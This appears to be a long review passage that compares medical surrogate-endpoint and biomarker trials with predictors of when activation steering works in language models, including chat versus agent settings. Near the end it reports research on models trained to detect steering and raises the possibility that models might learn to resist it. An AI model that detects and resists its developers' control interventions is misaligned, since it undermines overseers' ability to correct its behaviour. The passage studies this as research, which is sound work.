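An enrichment trial leaves out patients without the marker. *A phase 3 trial evaluating panitumumab plus best supportive care* randomised 377 patients, all with unmutated KRAS in the region tested, and median survival was 10.0 months with panitumumab and 7.4 months without it. Earlier trials had already shown that patients with the mutation did not benefit, so it made sense to exclude them. An enrichment trial alone cannot show that the marker matters, because the drug might also have helped the patients it left out.

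A marker-guided strategy trial is the most direct test of clinical utility, but it is inefficient when many patients would get the same treatment in either group. In TASTE, 53 of the 76 patients in the marker-guided group received the same chemotherapy as the comparison group. If a marker changes the treatment of 30 per cent of patients and raises those patients' chance of success by 20 percentage points, the difference between the whole groups is only 6 points. Detecting that takes about 11 times as many patients as detecting a 20-point difference.

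Such a trial can also make a useless marker look good. In case A above, following the score succeeds 60 per cent of the time and always steering succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so a trial comparing those two policies would favour the score. But always prompting succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the trial has to compare the score with the best fixed method. Tests for choosing layers need the same comparison, because a fixed late layer did almost as well as choosing by lens accuracy in Billa's experiments.

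The stratified design is usually practical for steering small models, because running both methods on a concept takes little compute. Enrichment is more appealing when measuring the outcome takes a lot of work, for example when people have to grade long conversations.

### SHIVA and the quality of the match

By the early 2010s, several cancer drugs had worked well in patients whose tumours had a particular molecular change, and doctors increasingly gave these drugs to patients with the same change in other kinds of tumour. *Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy* reports the French SHIVA trial, which tested this practice. The researchers screened 741 patients with advanced cancer, found that 293 had a change matching an available drug, and randomised 195 of those to the matched drug or a treatment of their doctor's choice. The disease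 took a median of 2.3 months to progress with matched drugs and 2.0 months with the doctor's choice (hazard ratio 0.88, p = 0.41).

*Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* attributes the failure as much to the matching as to the idea behind it. Many pairings had little biological support, and most of the matched drugs came from two classes, hormone treatments and PI3K inhibitors. Even when a marker is accurate and a drug is effective in its usual setting, the rule that connects them may be wrong for a new kind of tumour.

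*Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* (Marchetti, Curigliano and colleagues, 2025) reports the Italian ROME trial, which randomised 400 patients to standard care or to tailored treatment chosen by a panel of experts who discussed each case. Tumours shrank in 17.5 per cent of patients on tailored treatment and 10 per cent of those on standard care. Median time to progression was 3.5 months with tailored treatment and 2.8 months with standard care (hazard ratio 0.66). Overall survival did not differ significantly, but more than half of the patients on standard care switched to tailored treatment once their disease progressed, which would hide some of any survival benefit.

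Neither trial gave the targeted drugs to patients without the matching change, so the results can't separate the value of the marker from the value of the drug. Both trials tested the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing a treatment from a measurement. A steering predictor also needs such a rule. An engineer who reads "steer if lens accuracy is above 0.1" in a paper about single-word answers and applies it to honesty is using the rule outside the setting where it was tested, much as the SHIVA doctors did.

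### The Duke gene signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work on a patient's tumour. They started with laboratory-grown cancer cells in which other researchers had measured the activity of thousands of genes and the response to many drugs. For each drug, they combined the genes whose activity best separated sensitive cells from resistant ones into a "signature". They reported that these signatures also predicted how patients had responded. If this was right, a doctor could use a tumour sample to choose a drug instead of trying one after another.

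Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the results. The published methods were too vague to follow, so they had to infer from the data what the Duke group had done. Most of the errors they found were simple. Some gene lists were off by one row, so they contained the genes next to the ones the software had selected. In some data the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, so a doctor who followed the signature could have given a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Some test samples appeared more than once, a few of them with both labels. A later signature for cisplatin listed ERCC1, which the software did not select when Baggerly and Coombes reran the analysis.

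Baggerly and Coombes first published their concerns in 2007, and the Duke group replied that the method worked. Duke went on to enroll more than 100 patients with lung or breast cancer in three trials that used the signatures to help choose chemotherapy. After Baggerly and Coombes published a fuller account in 2009, Duke suspended the trials and asked outside experts to review the method. The reviewers approved it without seeing a new critique that Baggerly and Coombes had sent to the university, and the trials resumed in early 2010. Duke stopped them again that July, after a newsletter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar, and later closed them permanently.

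The group then retracted the *Nature Medicine* paper and several others. In one notice, *Retraction*, Salter, Acharya and colleagues (2011) explain that some of the validation data had been labeled with the wrong clinical responses. With the correct labels, the signatures failed to predict response in two instances. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had also falsified data. *Ensuring Quality Standards and Reproducible Research for Data Analysis Services in Oncology* uses the affair to argue that analyses of medical data should require independent certification, as boilers and hair-dryers do in Germany.

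The US National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, for rules that would prevent a repeat. Its 2012 report, *Evolution of Translational Omics*, requires developers to lock the laboratory steps, computer code, cutoffs and intended use before validating a test. They should also make the data and code available to others. They must then confirm the locked test on samples not used in its development, preferably from another institution. The test may direct treatment in a trial only after this confirmation, and if the procedure changes, it must be validated again. The cancer institute followed with its own list of criteria, which *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* (McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues, 2013) explains point by point.

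For a steering predictor, the lock would cover the exact model version, the prompts and their template, the token position, the layer or the rule for choosing it, the formula, the cutoff and the software. Another group should then be able to run the locked code on new concepts and get a forecast for each before steering any of them. This would catch a misaligned row or a duplicated test case, which can occur as easily in a table of activations as in a table of genes.

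Reversed labels would be harder to notice. If someone swaps the examples with and without the behaviour, the steering vector points the opposite way, but directional agreement, d′, the signal-to-noise ratio and probe accuracy stay the same. All four would still predict success for a refusal vector that makes the model refuse less. A few steered answers would reveal the mistake, so even a predictor that has passed every other test should be used with a short steering run to check the sign.

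## When a surrogate endpoint misleads

A short steering run measures only a surrogate endpoint for the model's behaviour in use. In medicine, some drugs have improved a surrogate endpoint but raised the death rate.

### Steadier heartbeats, better cholesterol and more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people with more of them are more likely to die. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives, and a large trial began testing this in 1987. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes the design in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Every patient first tried the drugs without blinding. The researchers then randomised only those whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80 per cent, so the surrogate, the number of extra beats, had already improved in everyone they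 randomised.

Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). Irregular heartbeats caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so patients on the drugs died more often of the problem the drugs seemed to control. Fainting and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so they would have given little warning. The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, but had to stop that trial early too because of excess deaths.

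The second failure involved cholesterol. Heart attacks are less common in people with high HDL cholesterol and more common in people with high LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) randomised 15,067 patients to take atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1 per cent and LDL had fallen by 24.9 per cent in the patients taking torcetrapib.

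The trial was planned to last about four and a half years, but the investigators stopped it after a median of 550 days because more patients were dying on torcetrapib. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 1.2 per cent of the 7,533 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 0.8 per cent of the 7,534 patients not on it. There were 49 cardiovascular deaths on torcetrapib and 35 in the other group, and 40 and 20 deaths respectively from other causes. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, but that doesn't neatly explain the deaths, because patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die.

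### A surrogate that held up

Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, review the other drugs of this type. Some of them work for a company developing one, but the main results come from large randomised trials. In a trial of 15,871 patients, dalcetrapib raised HDL by 31 to 40 per cent with almost no effect on LDL, and did not reduce the rate of heart attacks and similar events (hazard ratio 1.04). Raising HDL alone therefore seems to do little for the heart.

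LDL has been a much better surrogate. Several classes of drug lower it in different ways, and the risk of cardiovascular disease falls roughly in proportion, by about 22 per cent for each millimole per litre. People who inherit variants that lower LDL also have less heart disease, and the benefit per unit of LDL is about the same whichever of four genes is involved. Anacetrapib, which blocks CETP as torcetrapib does, reduced major coronary events from 11.8 to 10.8 per cent in a trial of 30,449 patients, about as much as its effect on LDL would suggest.

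But torcetrapib also lowered LDL. Levels were about 0.58 millimoles per litre lower in the torcetrapib group, which by the 22 per cent rule should eventually have meant about 13 per cent fewer cardiovascular events, but the group had 25 per cent more. Nurmohamed and colleagues blame effects unrelated to CETP, including a rise in the hormones aldosterone and cortisol, because torcetrapib has these effects even in animals that have no CETP. LDL can therefore be a reliable guide for many drugs and still fail for one that has other effects like these.

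### Four causal routes to failure

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four such types of failure in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). Each departs from the ideal case, in which the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the surrogate.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Off the causal path | The disease affects both the surrogate and the outcome, but changing the surrogate does not change the outcome |
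| One path of several | The treatment blocks the path that runs through the surrogate, and the disease does its damage by another |
| Bypass | The treatment changes the outcome without a matching change in the surrogate |
| Unregistered harm | The treatment also does something unrelated to the disease, which the surrogate does not measure |

HDL appears to be off the causal path. Steering failed in the same way in Bourrel and colleagues' experiment with Wav2Vec2, where it reversed the probe's prediction of a speaker's sex but did not reduce transcription errors.

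ROME edits can fail because a fact reaches the output through several paths. An edit that works for one wording of a question may fail for another, as happened in GPT-J, so accuracy on the original question can be a poor surrogate for whether the edit has replaced the old fact in the model.

Bypass can only be illustrated by analogy. If a vector made a model decline harmful requests in gentle language, a program that searches for stock phrases, like the one Khan and colleagues used, would miss much of the improvement. No study has shown an engineer rejecting a good vector for this reason.

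Anand's experiment with AlphaEdit is a clear case of unregistered harm, since every edit succeeded while the model's general knowledge collapsed.

One response is to measure many more things early. In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) examined 200 proteins whose levels had changed after three months in blood samples from the torcetrapib trial. They used genetic data to estimate how these changes affect health. Six proteins appeared to affect blood pressure, and for four of them the forecast matched the rise seen in the trial. This is weak evidence, because guessing the direction at random would get at least four of six right about a third of the time. Measuring many things is easier with a language model, because a team can test dozens of behaviours directly instead of inferring them from proteins.

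### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice asked when a test of a treatment's effect on a surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give two conditions that are sufficient together:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first condition requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. The second requires only that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. Extra heartbeats and HDL both meet the second condition, which is the one researchers usually check when they report a correlation.

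*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes Prentice's way of checking full capture, which is to regress the outcome on the treatment, add the surrogate, and see whether the treatment's coefficient falls to zero. But in a small study the coefficient may be too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding the surrogate also means the comparison is no longer between randomised groups. Among patients with the same good surrogate value, some of the treated ones needed the drug to reach it, while the untreated ones reached it without the drug and are probably healthier.

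A correlation between a surrogate and the true outcome across individuals is not enough to show that the surrogate predicts an intervention's effect. Patients with mild disease tend to have good surrogate values and long lives, whatever the drug does. In steering, easy prompts tend to score well on both a quick test and a careful one. The correlation may come entirely from differences in how ill the patients are or how easy the prompts are, which the intervention does not alter.

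### Individuals and trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed a method that separates two associations. The individual-level association is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, after removing differences between trials and between treatment groups. The trial-level association uses one pair of numbers from each trial i, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (αᵢ) and its effect on the outcome (βᵢ). The researchers fit a line through these pairs:

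βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line explains. If it is close to 1, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome well. In practice, each α and β is an estimate, so the full method uses a hierarchical model of patients and trials together.

In this invented example, steering vectors are the trials and prompts are the patients. A team scores three prompts from 0 to 100, using both a quick test and a careful human grade. Without steering, the prompts score 20, 40 and 60 on both. Each of four vectors shifts the scores of all three prompts by the same amount.

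| Vector | Quick scores after steering | Human grades after steering | Effect on quick score | Effect on human grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 45, 65 | 15, 35, 55 | +5 | −5 |
| B | 25, 45, 65 | 25, 45, 65 | +5 | +5 |
| C | 35, 55, 75 | 15, 35, 55 | +15 | −5 |
| D | 35, 55, 75 | 25, 45, 65 | +15 | +5 |

The correlation between quick scores and human grades is exactly 1 for every vector. But the average effect on the human grade is zero whether the quick score rises by 5 or by 15, so the trial-level R² is 0. An engineer who chose C over B because C's quick score rose three times as much would make the model worse.

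*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case that is almost as extreme. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and in some of them no tumour remains when the surgeon operates. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining tumour had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But a drug's effect on tumour clearance was barely related to its effect on relapse or death (trial-level R² of 0.03), so drugs that cleared more tumours did not predictably keep more patients free of relapse.

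They also suggest a non-biological reason. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have a tumour, which would reduce the difference in survival between the original drugs. Engineers could create the same effect by retuning every vector that does badly on the quick test. The retuned vectors might then work as well as the others, and the original quick scores would seem to predict nothing.

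### How strong the association should be

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the public health system, uses two cut-offs for the trial-level correlation R. It treats a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper end is no higher than 0.7. If neither condition holds, the institute may still accept a large effect on the surrogate, using the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit.

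Taking square roots of the R² values that Buyse and colleagues report makes it possible to apply these cut-offs:

| Surrogate for later outcome | Trials | R² (95% interval) | Interval for R | By IQWiG's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remaining tumour, for relapse or death in breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | 0.00–0.50 | Invalid |
| Disease-free survival, for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | 0.82–1.00 | Unclear, just short of valid |
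| Time without progression, for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | 0.94–1.00 | Valid |
| The same surrogate, later trials | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | 0.49–0.82 | Unclear |

Buyse and colleagues give disease-free survival as an example of a good surrogate, but it falls slightly short of the stricter cut-off, partly because the interval from eight trials is wide. Even that result came after they excluded one outlying trial.

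The colorectal figures show that a surrogate can become less predictive over time. In the earlier trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few further treatments, so delayed progression was closely associated with longer survival. Later patients had more options after progression, and the association weakened. A surrogate for steering could weaken similarly if developers changed what happens after the steered layer, for example by adding a filter that rewrites harmful answers.

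Regulators often accept surrogates with less support than IQWiG asks for. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given some drugs for serious diseases accelerated approval based on surrogates, on condition that later trials confirm the benefit. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) reports that the FDA has withdrawn such approvals for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020, and for nine other drugs. These figures don't give a failure rate, because they leave out the approvals that later trials supported, but they show that surrogates continued to fail after torcetrapib.

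### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment raises the surrogate but does harm, even though higher surrogate values go with better outcomes. In CAST, the most famous example, the harm came from something the drugs did besides suppressing extra beats, but the paradox can arise even when the surrogate fully determines the outcome.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever an internal refusal score is above zero. Out of 100 harmful requests, 70 score 5, 20 score 1 and 10 score −3, so the model refuses 90. A steering vector raises the 70 to 7, lowers the 20 to −2 and leaves the 10 alone. The average score rises from 3.4 to 4.2, but the model now refuses only 70 requests. Raising the 70 scores made no difference because the model already refused those requests, while lowering the other 20 took them below zero. Both of Prentice's conditions still hold, since refusal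 depends only on the score.

Three conditions together rule the paradox out:

1. Among untreated patients, a higher surrogate value never goes with a worse average outcome.
2. At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated ones.
3. For every cut-off, the treatment leaves at least as large a share of patients above it.

The refusal example breaks the last condition, because the share of requests above zero falls from 90 to 70 per cent. A team can check that condition from the surrogate alone by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. Checking the other two conditions requires outcome data, which a new study lacks if it measures only the surrogate. An earlier study can supply outcome data, but the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome may have changed since.

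*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) tries to quantify that risk using one earlier study that measured both surrogate and outcome. The method uses that study to estimate two curves, which give the average outcome at each surrogate value with and without treatment. It then generates many slightly different pairs of curves, applies each pair to the surrogate values in the new study, and calculates the share of pairs for which the treatment comes out harmful. This share is called the resilience probability, although a low value is reassuring. It depends on how far the researcher lets the generated curves differ from the estimated ones, and one study can't show how much difference is realistic. The paper does not claim formal guarantees about how often the method will be right.

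Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, instead use several earlier trials to estimate the amount of straying. They prove that the estimated probability of harm approaches the true one as the number of trials and patients grows, provided the new trial's curves come from the same family as the old ones. That condition is a serious limit. For example, statin trials would probably not have suggested that a drug could lower LDL and also raise aldosterone.

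*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guards against the worst case. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so the data are compatible with many patterns of individual benefit and harm. The method rescales the surrogate so that, on average, effects on it do not go in the opposite direction to effects on the outcome under any pattern the researcher considers plausible. When the data can't rule out harm, the rescaled surrogate shrinks towards zero, which in effect means it should not be used. The guarantee covers only the patterns the researcher considers plausible, and it assumes that patients with the same characteristics respond alike in the old and new populations.

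Steering researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by comparing each prompt's steered and unsteered answers, with random sampling switched off. They still need the true outcome for some of those answers, and a modest number can go a long way. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, study AI models that predict a patient's outcome from a cheap test such as a heart tracing. They stress that an accurate predictor can still be a bad surrogate, because the treatment may work in a way that the test does not pick up. Where they can't justify assuming otherwise, they correct the estimate with a few real outcomes:

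corrected effect = average predicted effect + average (true effect − predicted effect) where both are known

Suppose an automatic grader finds that a steering vector raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points across 5,000 requests. People then read the steered and unsteered answers to a random 200 of those requests and find that the grader overstated the gain by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 12 points. This estimate is valid even if the grader is wrong about steered text, but its precision depends heavily on the human judgements on those 200 requests.

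### When waiting costs more

The main argument for surrogates is that they save time and money. In the trials of HER2-positive breast cancer, it took about six years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die. Waiting for deaths could therefore make a trial twice as long, while patients outside it go without a drug that may work. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming acknowledge in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* that the resources needed for trials of direct patient outcomes give researchers a powerful incentive to look for something quicker.

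Sometimes the quicker decision turns out well. Hsiao and Parast recount that the FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced their abnormal cells, and later studies found that patients also lived longer. The FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but the drug did not help the patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

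Saving time is a weaker reason to use a surrogate in most steering experiments, because a full test of a small model takes hours rather than years. It is a stronger reason when the true outcome is rare or appears only after release. A company that discovers its public model is helping people make weapons can't wait months to see whether a refusal vector reduces real misuse. It could add the vector after a quick test, keep its other safeguards in place, and start the slower test at the same time. The FDA has moved towards a similar rule for accelerated approvals, with draft guidance saying that the confirmatory trial should be under way when it approves the drug.

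## Whether a predictor transfers to new models and to agents

A predictor of steering success could weaken when engineers apply it to a newer model or use the same model for a different purpose, as the surrogate for survival in colorectal cancer weakened. Medical statisticians check for this with external validation, in which they fix every detail of the predictor and then test it on cases that were not used to design it.

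### A ladder of new cases

We can roughly order external validation tests for steering from weakest to strongest. The weakest changes only the prompts. Stronger tests use new concepts, then new model families, new steering methods and finally new deployment settings, such as moving from chat to an agent that uses tools. A predictor can still pass a stronger test after failing a weaker one. For example, lens accuracy measured on one model predicted steering on another with ρ between 0.64 and 0.88, but it could not reliably rank a mixed set of concepts within a single model.

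Most published tests on several models are also less strict than external validation. Researchers usually compute a new correlation for each model, which can show that the relationship exists there but not that a cutoff from earlier models still predicts correctly. Billa came closer to external validation by taking lens-accuracy cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.1 from three models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, then checking them on two larger models. All five models had the same concept families, so this tested transfer only to new models.

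| Predictor | Furthest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | Same formula on six models from three families | r = 0.69 to 0.82 within each model |
| d′ for choosing a layer (Hundia and colleagues) | Same formula on three models | Top layer kept a median of 83% of the best gain on multiple choice |
| Lens accuracy (Billa) | Cutoffs from three models, checked on two others | Held, for the same concepts |
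| Neighbour density (Khan and colleagues) | Another model family, Qwen | Relationship reversed |
| SAE feature statistics (Duan) | New texts, with the formula refitted for each model | Benefit varied by model |
| First steered tokens (Fan and colleagues) | 30 new concepts, and a second steering method on one model | Macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.72 on new concepts; partial transfer between methods |

All six tests used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about frontier models, the most capable models that leading companies deploy. Billa cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correspond to directions that change its behaviour. This shows that steering can work in a much larger model, but the researchers did not test whether lens accuracy predicts where steering works.

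There is little evidence on whether predictors transfer to new steering methods. On Qwen3-1.7B, Fan and colleagues trained their predictor on difference-of-means vectors and tested it on probe-based ones, and vice versa. They first removed the vector's length and the steering strength, because both depend heavily on the method. The predictor kept some of its accuracy.

Predictors based on classification accuracy may transfer less well between methods. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions ranging from a trained probe to the difference of means. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classifying examples was.

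### Steering methods that work on some models only

Steering methods also work much better on some models than on others, and a predictor has to account for this. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had used only a few models.

Two of the methods were function vectors, which Nadaf also tested, and task vectors. Both reuse activations from worked examples of a task. The researchers compared the steered model's accuracy with no examples in the prompt to the model's accuracy with five worked examples. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which steering recovered at least half, 90 per cent or all of the five-example accuracy.

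| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings using the same questions they tested on. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors.

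The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. It raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26 to 32 per cent, but left Llama 2 7B's and Llama 3 8B's unchanged and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44 to 39 per cent. DoLa relies on the correct answer gaining probability gradually from layer to layer, but Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers often jump in probability at the same layer. Comparing that layer with earlier ones therefore does little to separate them.

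None of the design features they checked, including the number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size and context length, explained the differences. Gemma 2 9B, which its developers had trained to imitate a larger model, behaved very differently from the rest. An engineer therefore can't tell from a new model's specifications whether it resembles the models on which a predictor worked.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

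Braun lists poor performance outside the original context as a known weakness of steering vectors, citing Tan and colleagues. But Tan and colleagues found that vectors generalise reasonably well, with exceptions. They tested this by changing the instructions in a multiple-choice test, whereas companies increasingly use models as agents.

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) compares steering in chat and in agents. The July version measured effects mostly at one or a few steering strengths. Pinto later replaced it with a version that tests a much wider range of strengths in both settings, and the midpoints below come from that later version.

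Each of 200 requests appeared once as an ordinary chat message and once in ReAct, a common agent format in which the model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result before continuing. The wording of the task was identical. One set of tests used a vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests. At each strength α, Pinto measured how often the model gave a coherent refusal, then fitted an S-shaped curve of the kind pharmacologists use for drug doses. Its usual form is

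refusal rate = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (m/α)ᵏ)

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the midpoint, the strength that gives half the full effect. Pinto's outcome is the shift in the midpoint, m in the agent minus m in chat. A negative shift means the agent needs less strength than chat to reach half the full effect.

| Model | Shift in midpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
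| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −886 | −945 to −806 |

The units differ between models because the models' activations differ enormously in size. The shift was about +8 per cent of the typical activation length in Llama and −22 per cent in Gemma. Pinto's figures imply that Llama's midpoint rose from about 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent, so an engineer who kept the chat setting would get much less refusal than expected. On Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma, the engineer would get more refusal than expected.

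Only Llama provides evidence of an upward shift, and that evidence is fragile. Under a stricter rule for excluding very high strengths, Llama's interval runs from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. However, Pinto's rules for admitting results made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones. Even if Llama's true shift were zero, no single correction would suit all four models.

Unlike the agent prompts, the chat prompts also contained an instruction that encouraged the model to comply. Without it, a model should be easier to push into refusing, which could explain part of the downward shifts, but not why vectors that reduce refusal also needed less strength in agents on both models with usable results.

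Simple differences in scale don't explain the shifts either. The agent's activations were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in all five cases that Pinto checked, so the same vector was larger relative to them. That should lower the midpoint on every model, but Llama's rose. The vector's effect also carried through to the late layers. In the July tests on three model families, its effect on late-layer activations was 83 to 116 per cent as large in the agent as in chat. The change in behaviour in those tests came from the ReAct format itself, before the model had read any tool results.

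### Why a ratio at one strength misleads

The July version summarised each comparison as the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. This ratio depends heavily on the steering strength at which the researcher measures it. Suppose the refusal rate ranges from 0 to 100 per cent in both settings, k is 8, and the midpoint is 5 in chat and 6 in the agent.

| Strength | Refusals in chat | Refusals in agent | Ratio |
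|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.4% | 3.8% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 18.9% | 0.38 |
| 6 | 81.1% | 50.0% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 0.99 |

Steering appears to lose three quarters of its effect in agents if tested only at strength 4, and none if tested only at strength 10. Neither test alone can show whether a higher strength would restore the effect. A ratio of 0.62 might mean that the agent needs a higher strength to reach the chat level of refusals, which an engineer can correct, or that its refusals can never rise above 62 per cent of that level.

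Something similar seems to have happened with Llama. The July test used strength 4, which is below both of the midpoints implied by the later sweep, on a part of the curve where a small shift makes a large difference. The ratio for inducing refusal was 0.057, which made steering look almost ineffective in agents. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio at strength 24 was at least 3.68. Pinto could give only a lower bound because the agent was already refusing almost everything.

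The ratio can't even reliably show which way the midpoint moved. Pinto compared readings from the one test with an upward shift to readings from tests with downward shifts, and the intervals for the ratios overlapped in nine of the 80 comparisons.

### A perfect forecaster that failed on the next model

Pinto also tried to forecast the shift without generating any text. The forecaster measures how strongly a push along the vector changes the model's next-token predictions in chat prompts and in agent prompts. Its forecasts ranked the shifts perfectly across four model families (ρ = +1.000) and again across five. But its accuracy depended on a technical choice in the calculation, and under every alternative that Pinto considered defensible, it did worse than guessing the average.

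Before sweeping the next model, Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered predictions that the shift would be positive and that, relative to the size of the activations, it would be the largest of the six models. Both predictions were wrong, and the shift was strongly negative, with an interval far from zero. The formula that best fitted the earlier models predicted a shift of +56, extrapolating more than 6,000 times beyond the range of its data. A rule from the underlying theory, which predicted only the sign and was not fitted to data, got the direction right, but so would always guessing a downward shift.

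Pinto had also compared the forecaster with two of Billa's measurements on four models, forecasting each model's shift from the other three:

| Basis of the forecast | Average error, in units of strength |
|---|---|
| Average shift | 9.39 |
| Lens accuracy | 68.83 |
| Sensitivity to small random pushes | 2.96 |
| Pinto's forecaster | 0.28 |

Lens accuracy, which measures whether the output matrix already gives the right token partway through the model, had more than 300 times the squared error of guessing the average. This does not count against Billa's own results, because Billa proposed lens accuracy for choosing concepts and layers within one setting, and Pinto claims only that it does not transfer to this shift. Pinto also had to adapt the measure to refusal, using a list of tokens associated with refusing or complying. The exact size of the error means little, since a line fitted to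 three models can predict the fourth very poorly.

The low errors in the table need as much caution as the high one, because all four shifts were downward. Llama, the only model with an upward shift, is missing from the table because Pinto's forecaster gave no usable value for it. The sensitivity measurement may still be worth pursuing, but nobody has tested it on a model where the midpoint rises.

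Pinto has registered a test of Braun's two predictors, directional agreement and d′, but has not run it. Both are computed from the examples used to build the vector. If those examples come only from chat, the predictors have the same values whether the vector is applied to a chatbot or an agent, so they can't predict a difference between the two. Computing them separately for chat and agent examples might help.

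### Models that can detect steering

Further training can also change how a model responds to steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when a vector had been added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Before fine-tuning, no model detected more than about 8 per cent. The skill was specific to certain directions, as Gemma 2 9B detected 89 per cent of vectors built like those in its training but only 1 per cent of vectors built by a method that gave quite different directions.

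Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. In Gemma, vectors that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer succeeded 39.6 per cent of the time after the training, compared with 14.1 per cent before. At high strengths, the original models often produced garbled text, while the retrained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A predictor fitted to the original Gemma could therefore underestimate how easily the retrained one can be steered. If a future model learned to resist the steering it detects, the same predictor would overestimate how easily that model can be steered.

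### When transfer is justified

An engineer has some reason to use a predictor in a new setting if the mechanism behind it can be shown to hold there. For DoLa, plotting the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers at each layer would be enough to check this. If both jump at the same layer, the engineer knows before applying DoLa that contrasting layers will do little to favor the correct answer.

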